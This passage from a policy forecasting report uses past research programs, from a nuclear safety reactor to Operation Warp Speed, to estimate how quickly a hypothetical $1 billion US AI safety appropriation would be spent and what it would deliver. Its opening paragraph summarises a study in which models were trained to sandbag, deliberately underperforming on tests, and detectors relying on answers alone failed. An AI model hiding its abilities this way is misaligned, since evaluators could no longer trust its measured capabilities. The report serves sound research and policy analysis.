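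Research on harder problems has moved more slowly. In December 2025 the British institute and outside collaborators published a study of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team trained models to hide their abilities, and another tried to identify them. Methods that relied only on the models' answers could not reliably tell a model that was hiding an ability from one that lacked it. Further training on correct examples did bring out the hidden abilities, but it could also improve honest models, so they could easily be mistaken for sandbagging ones. Nobody has a dependable test for sandbagging yet, so for now the study mainly shows that evaluations can miss abilities a model has. The Alignment Project's first grantees have had their awards for less than a year, and most have not yet published results.

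## What the cases show about speed, spending and results

The table compares all the cases, including the young AI institutes. Sums are in 2026 dollars, adjusted roughly for consumer prices. The last column shows each case's results on delivery, use and reviewers' findings, in that order.

| Case | Trigger | Sum ($bn) | Months to law | Months to half obligated | Promised result | Results tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
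| **Safety research** | | | | | | |
| LOFT reactor | None clear | 0.2 (construction) | Unknown | Unknown, at most 88 | Data on loss-of-coolant accidents | Yes, late; yes; redesigns and weak management |
| ELSI, 1990–2003 | None | 0.2–0.3 | No trigger | Yearly budget | Policy options on genetics | Partly; partly; no reliable route into policy |
| Nanotechnology safety, 2006–10 | None | 0.5 | No trigger | Yearly budget | Knowledge of risks | Partly; partly; 18% of projects not clearly about risk |
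| UK AI institute | ChatGPT | 0.1 | 5 (announcement) | Unknown | Tests of advanced AI | Yes; partly; concern about access to models |
| US AI institute | ChatGPT | 0.01 | 15 | Unknown | Tests of advanced AI | Yes; partly; unknown |
| **Protective technology** | | | | | | |
| NIAID biodefense, 2003 | Anthrax letters | 2.7 | 17 | At most 7 | Research toward drugs and vaccines | Partly; partly; scientists divided |
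| Project BioShield | Anthrax letters | 10 | 24 | About 100 | Stockpile of drugs and vaccines | Partly; partly; first contract premature |
| Carbon capture plants | Recession | 5 | 5 | Under 20 | Working plants | 3 of 11; partly; hasty selection, poor cost control |
| Operation Warp Speed | Covid-19 | 50 | 2 | About 12 | 300 million vaccine doses | Yes; yes; sound trials, one bad factory |
| RECOVER | Covid-19 | 1.5 | 12 | 9 to 30 | Understanding and treatment of long Covid | No treatment yet; no; patients critical |
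| **General research** | | | | | | |
| NIH doubling | None | 24 a year by 2003 | No trigger | Yearly budget | More medical research | Yes; yes; painful plateau |
| NIH stimulus grants | Financial crisis | 16 | 5 | About 8 | Research and jobs by late 2010 | Yes; yes; studies disagree on quality |
| CHIPS research | None clear | 12 | Unknown | 29, then reversed | National chip research center | No; no; plan incomplete |
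| **Never funded** | | | | | | |
| Pandemic plan, 2021 | Covid-19 | 79 over 7–10 years | Never | – | Vaccines within 100 days | – |
| Senate AI roadmap, 2024 | None clear | 34 a year | Never | – | More AI research | – |
| Nanotechnology safety minimum, 2008 | None | 0.2 a year | Never | – | At least 10% for safety | – |

Some entries are less certain than they look. BioShield's 100 months depends on the assumption that the pace was even between two published totals. Warp Speed's 12 months is measured against the $40 billion that HHS had allocated by August 2021. Measured against what officials had committed by March 2021, it would be about seven months from the first law, because GAO had counted more than $10 billion in obligations, about half of that amount, by October 15, 2020. Either measure is defensible. The British package of October 2026 is missing because Parliament hasn't approved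 it yet.

For protective technology, the median time from trigger to law is 12 months, with a range of 2 to 24. Safety research has only two dated cases, which took 5 and 15 months, and general research has one, which took 5 months.

We can only estimate a range for the median time from a law's passage until half the money was obligated, because several cases have just an upper or lower limit. For protective technology, the median is between 9 and 20 months, though individual cases range from 7 months or less to about 100. The two general research cases took 8 and 29 months. LOFT is the only case of safety research, the kind closest to AI safety, and for it we have data on construction progress instead of obligations. The median across all eight cases is between 10 and 25 months.

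### Explanations for speed and for results

The earlier cases suggest several reasons why some programs committed money faster than others. The table lists the eight cases that can be dated at least roughly, from fastest to slowest. The order of RECOVER and the carbon capture plants relative to the cases next to them is uncertain.

| Case | Months to half obligated | Deadline within two years | Defined product | Agency used to such awards | Earlier work to build on |
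|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIAID biodefense | At most 7 | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| NIH stimulus | About 8 | Yes | No | Yes | Much |
| Warp Speed | About 12 | No | Yes | Yes | Much |
| Carbon capture | Under 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| RECOVER | 9 to 30 | No | No | Yes | Little |
| CHIPS research | 29 | No | Partly | No | Some |
| LOFT | At most 88 | No | Changed midway | Yes | Little |
| BioShield | About 100 | No | Yes | No | Some |

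A short spending deadline and an agency's experience predict a program's speed about equally well, but both patterns could be coincidence. All three programs with a short deadline are among the five fastest. If deadlines had no effect and we assigned the three labels at random, this would happen 18% of the time (10 of the 56 possible combinations). Coincidence is more likely still because we noticed the pattern after looking at four explanations. The two programs whose agencies lacked experience, CHIPS and BioShield, are among the three slowest, which would happen by chance 11% of the time. Both also lacked a short deadline, so we can't separate the two explanations using the table.

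Having a defined product doesn't predict speed. BioShield could specify exactly what it wanted to buy, yet it was the slowest program in the table.

Experience alone doesn't keep a project on schedule and on budget either. In its 1971 review of the Atomic Energy Commission, GAO compared LOFT with four other projects the agency was building. The estimated cost of a second safety reactor, the Power Burst Facility, had also doubled, from $8.1 million to $16.1 million, and its completion date had slipped by about four years. But a $250 million particle accelerator, more than seven times as expensive as LOFT even after LOFT's price doubled, was on budget and expected to produce its first full-energy beam a year early. GAO found significant design changes in every project. The accelerator kept to its schedule even though its main design change allowed it to reach energies up to two and a half times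 as high as planned. On the two safety reactors, the commission changed the test programs along with the designs, and GAO named the redesigns as one cause of delay. Design changes may do more harm when a project's purpose changes too. This is weak evidence, though, because GAO chose the accelerator for its size and the other four projects because it had already seen signs of trouble.

Different factors also explain speed and results. A deadline got the carbon capture money committed on time, but most of the plants never opened. Earlier research contributed more to results. Warp Speed drew on years of work on related viruses, and the BioShield products that eventually won approval were already partway through development.

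Continued funding mattered after the first results came in. LOFT ran 36 experiments for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission between 1976 and 1982, and 8 more for the international program that followed, according to the OECD LOFT Project. Because LOFT was still running in 1979, the laboratory could start studying small leaks soon after Three Mile Island. The NIH stimulus grants were not followed by continued funding, and many of the laboratories they supported were soon looking for money again.

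The cases also suggest that it matters whether someone is waiting to use the result, though we didn't set out to test this. Hospitals wanted the vaccines, and reactor regulators wanted LOFT's data, which was still useful 25 years after Congress authorized the project. Power companies no longer wanted carbon capture once gas became cheap and Congress failed to put a price on emissions. The people GAO interviewed about the carbon capture projects agreed that the technical problems could be solved and that economics had decided which projects ended. ELSI's scholars wrote for lawmakers, who were not required to read their work.

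### Estimating a success rate from a few cases

Three of the eleven carbon capture projects (27%) became working plants. With so few cases, this rate is a poor forecast for the next project. If all eleven had failed, the rate would have been 0%, but that would not have shown that success was impossible.

A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose each project has the same unknown chance $p$ of success, and that before seeing any results we regard every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a "uniform prior"). After $s$ successes in $n$ independent cases, the probability of each value of $p$ is proportional to

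$$p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}$$

and its mean is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives 4/13, or 31%, for the carbon capture plants. The 95% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the probability, runs from 10% to 57%. The estimate is 20% for the coal projects alone (1 success in 8), with an interval of 3% to 48%, and 60% for the industrial projects (2 in 3), with an interval of 19% to 93%. If the counts were all we knew, the difference between coal and industry could easily be luck, because the last two intervals overlap so much.

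The rule is optimistic about hard problems, because it gives a 50% chance of success before there is any evidence. Tom Davidson addressed this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines*, which estimated when researchers might build an AI system with human-level general abilities. He assigned a much lower chance to the first attempt, based on how often ambitious research projects had succeeded in the past. His central estimate was about an 8% chance by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% under other assumptions he found plausible. He offered it as a starting point for people to adjust based on actual progress in AI. We can make the same adjustment for the carbon capture projects. If we had expected one success in ten before seeing any of them, and gave that expectation the weight of ten cases, the estimate would fall from 31% to 4/21, or 19%.

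More importantly, the eleven projects weren't independent. The coal projects all faced cheap natural gas, the lack of a carbon law and the same deadline for stimulus money. FutureGen 2.0 counts as two projects, a power plant and a pipeline with storage, but the pipeline couldn't get financing while the plant's problems remained. GAO also found that none of the five projects with estimated budgets above $500 million were completed. Petra Nova eventually cost about $1 billion, so GAO must have used a lower estimate for it. One industrial project failed for a separate reason, when its owners canceled the methanol plant it was supposed to serve.

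Statisticians handle shared causes by calculating how many independent cases would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two projects' outcomes. Nobody knows $\rho$ for these plants. If it were 0.3, the eleven projects would be worth 2.75 independent ones. Keeping the same proportion of successes, the estimate becomes 37% and the interval runs from 5% to 79%. The mean rises only because the prior now counts for more. So the carbon capture record, which looks like the best set of numbers in the whole comparison, leaves us knowing little more than that such projects often fail.

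### How the choice of cases changes the estimate

We can apply the same rule to whole programs. The five cases in safety research and the five in protective technology were all funded to counter or study a danger. We count a program as a clear success only if it delivered its main promised result and people outside it made full use of that result. LOFT and Warp Speed qualify. If we also accept programs that partly met both tests, all ten except RECOVER qualify.

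| Cases counted | Clear successes | Estimate (95% interval) | At least partial successes | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten programs | 2 of 10 | 25% (6–52%) | 9 of 10 | 83% (59–98%) |
| Without Warp Speed | 1 of 9 | 18% (3–45%) | 8 of 9 | 82% (55–97%) |
| With the three unfunded proposals | 2 of 13 | 20% (5–43%) | 9 of 13 | 67% (42–87%) |
| Safety research only | 1 of 5 | 29% (4–64%) | 5 of 5 | 86% (54–100%) |

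Changing which cases are included moves the strict estimate by about ten percentage points, while changing the definition of success moves it by 47 to 64 points, depending on the row. Readers who see a claim that "most" or "few" safety programs succeed should therefore first check how the writer defined success.

Safety research scores slightly higher than the full set on the strict standard, even though both have a raw success rate of 20%, because the imaginary success and failure have more influence when there are only five cases. The two AI institutes are only a few years old, so their "partly" ratings may change.

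With the unfunded proposals included, the estimate is the chance that a serious proposal leads to a working program. A forecaster who already knows that a law has passed should leave those proposals out.

Including Warp Speed changes the funding figures much more than the success rates. It accounts for about 70% of the ten programs' total funding. Without it, the average per program falls from $7.0 billion to $2.3 billion, and the median falls from about $1 billion to $0.5 billion. For safety research alone, the median is about $0.2 billion. Excluding Warp Speed also raises the median time to law for protective technology from 12 months to between 14 and 15.

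### A $1 billion appropriation in March 2027

Suppose Congress passes a $1 billion supplemental appropriation for AI safety research and the president signs it on March 31, 2027. Most of the money goes to NSF for grants and the rest to CAISI, the American AI institute, for testing. The agencies have until September 30, 2029 to obligate the money. No similar law was close to passing in December 2026.

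The sum would be several times the starting amount for any safety research program in the comparison. It has some precedent over a longer period, since LOFT cost roughly $200 million a year to run in today's money. It would equal about 11% of NSF's fiscal year 2025 budget, which was $9.1 billion according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

All figures are totals since the law passed, in millions of dollars:

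| By September 30 | Low: obligated | Low: paid | Middle: obligated | Middle: paid | High: obligated | High: paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 400 | 100 |
| 2028 | 200 | 30 | 500 | 190 | 950 | 550 |
| 2029 | 300 | 120 | 930 | 480 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 2030 | 300 | 220 | 930 | 700 | 1,000 | 900 |

On the middle path, the White House budget office takes up to a month to release the money, and NSF then has to write a call for proposals. The much smaller British Alignment Project took nearly seven months from opening its call to announcing awards, so NSF signs almost nothing by September 2027. It reaches the halfway point after 18 months, near the center of the 10-to-25-month range for the eight past cases.

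An unusually close precedent for payments is CBO's cost estimate for H.R. 5351, a bill that would authorize about $1.1 billion a year for NSF to support AI education. CBO assumed that Congress would provide the money near the start of fiscal year 2027 and based the timing of payments on similar programs. Its figures imply that NSF would pay out 4% of each year's money in the first year, 34% by the end of the second, 61% by the third and 78% by the fourth. A law signed in March would start half a year later, so the middle path uses values halfway between those for consecutive years. CBO's totals also imply that NSF would never spend about 7% of the money, and the same share lapses in the middle path.

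NSF's second year would be the difficult one. On this path the agencies sign $450 million of awards in fiscal year 2028. If half of that went to grants averaging $500,000, they would need 450 good proposals. The Alignment Project's first call drew about 800 applications from many countries, so NSF would have to fund more than half of a pool that size or attract many newcomers.

On the **high path**, agencies commit money as fast as NIH did with its 2009 stimulus funds, nearly half in seven months and almost all in under 20 months. They add to existing grants and buy computing power. They could also sign "other transaction agreements", as the Warp Speed officials did. GAO's *The Funding* notes that these flexible agreements can attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts, but pose some risk to accountability and transparency. Payments roughly follow CBO's average for civilian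 research, with three-quarters of the money paid out in two years.

At least two of the eight past cases reached the halfway point within about eight months, which gives a 30% chance under Laplace's rule. That is surely too high for AI safety, because NIAID and NIH both had large review systems and thousands of established applicants, and NIH also had a backlog of approved but unfunded proposals. About 10% seems more reasonable, unless the law directs most of the money to computing.

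**The low path.** This path combines the slow start of the CHIPS research program with its ending. The agencies decide to give most of the money to a new nonprofit research center and spend 2027 and 2028 setting it up. By September 2028, they have signed only $200 million of other awards. Officials sign a $400 million agreement with the center just before a new presidential term begins on January 20, 2029, less than 22 months after the law. The new administration voids the agreement, as the Commerce Department did with Natcast. The agencies award another $100 million before the September deadline, and the remaining $700 million expires. Unlike these agencies, Commerce could redirect its chip money because Congress had set no deadline for it.

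Using a new organization is plausible. The Cabinet Office has chosen a similar structure for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which will be an independent nonprofit, and new organizations don't always fail.

Cuts elsewhere could slow the work even without a cancellation. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from an association of social science groups, reports that the House spending bill for 2027 would give NSF $7.0 billion, about $1.75 billion less than it has now. The president had asked for a cut of nearly 55%. If the House figure became law, NSF could receive the whole $1 billion for AI safety and still have less money than before and fewer staff to review proposals. NSF might also relabel AI projects it already funds. Congress may well resist such cuts. For fiscal year 2026, it gave all five research agencies covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal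 Research and Development (R&D) Funding* more than the president had requested. However, the report suggests Congress may need to watch whether agencies carry out those budgets.

**People and results by 2030.** *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federal Investment in Research and Development* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, on average, 54% of federal research money pays for labor. That would be $540 million of the $1 billion, enough for 540 people for four years (2,160 years of work) at $250,000 per person per year including overheads. To spend the $1 billion, the agencies would have to nearly double the 2025 field of about 600 full-time technical researchers or spend much more than usual on computing.

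Results would probably come later than the payments. Of the ten programs that dealt with a danger, only Warp Speed had delivered its main result and had it fully used within three and a half years of its law passing. Laplace's rule gives a new program a 2/12, or 17%, chance of doing the same by September 2030. Individual projects could produce useful tests much sooner, as the British and American institutes did.

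### Whether AI is too different for any comparison

Every number in this forecast depends on past programs being similar enough to AI safety research to be informative. A skeptic can reasonably object that the comparison mixes reactors, vaccines and coal plants, and that AI's differences from all of them matter more than the similarities.

Researchers who look for lessons on regulating AI have the same problem. In a RAND report, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no perfect match. He considered nuclear technology a useful precedent if dangerous AI needs large resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, and genetic engineering a better guide if it is cheap and widely accessible. He chose the four partly because influential people were already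 citing them, so his list has the same bias toward famous examples as any list of well-known funding programs.

Forecasts can also be conditioned on what the funding buys. A program that mostly buys secure computing and well-specified tests should move about as fast as Warp Speed or the NIH stimulus, while one that pays for research on controlling systems nobody yet understands looks more like RECOVER. The $1 billion in the example would probably pay for both, and a forecaster who learned how Congress had divided it could weight the cases accordingly.

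Pay is the easiest difference to build into the forecast. None of the earlier programs had to recruit from companies that paid several times a government salary for nearly the same skills. If agencies had to pay $500,000 per researcher instead of $250,000, the $540 million would buy 1,080 years of work instead of 2,160. Goolsbee's correction for rising pay after increases in defense research was much smaller, so the past cases probably understate this problem. But higher pay doesn't obviously slow obligations, and it could speed them up because each award would be larger.

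The speed of change in AI is a more serious objection. In the middle path, the agencies have paid out just under half the money by September 2029, two and a half years after the law. Developers release new models every few months, so a test designed for the models of 2027 could be obsolete before researchers finish spending the grant. Reactors changed more slowly, yet the switch to zircaloy cladding still set LOFT back, and Idaho National Laboratory recounts that regulators already doubted whether results from such a small reactor would apply to large ones. The work on computer codes lasted, because engineers could apply them to plants that didn't exist when the tests began. General methods for testing AI might last in the same way, but nobody has shown that they will. A forecaster should probably lower their estimate of the chance that AI safety research is used, and lower it more for research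 tied to a particular model.

The third difference, which has no precedent in the cases, is that AI systems can increasingly do parts of the research themselves, such as writing code, running experiments and searching for flaws in other models. If this continues, the shortage of researchers could matter less, and an agency could turn money into research by buying computing power. That would make the high path more likely. The results could also be harder to trust, because someone would have to check work done by systems whose reliability is the subject of the research.

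Covid-19 vaccines offer a partial comparison. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but authorization took another eleven months, mostly for trials and manufacturing. In AI safety, the steps that remain slow might be checking the results and persuading companies to act on them.

These objections are much stronger against the estimates of results than against the estimates of timing. The time between a law and a signed grant depends on Congress, the White House budget office, the agencies' reviewers and the election calendar, and an AI safety program would face all of them. CBO evidently also considers older programs a useful guide to timing, since it used their spending patterns to estimate how quickly NSF would spend money on AI education. Officials could change those procedures in an emergency, as they did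 during the pandemic. Even then, Warp Speed took about a year from the first law to commit half of its money, with the support of Congress, the army and most of the drug industry.
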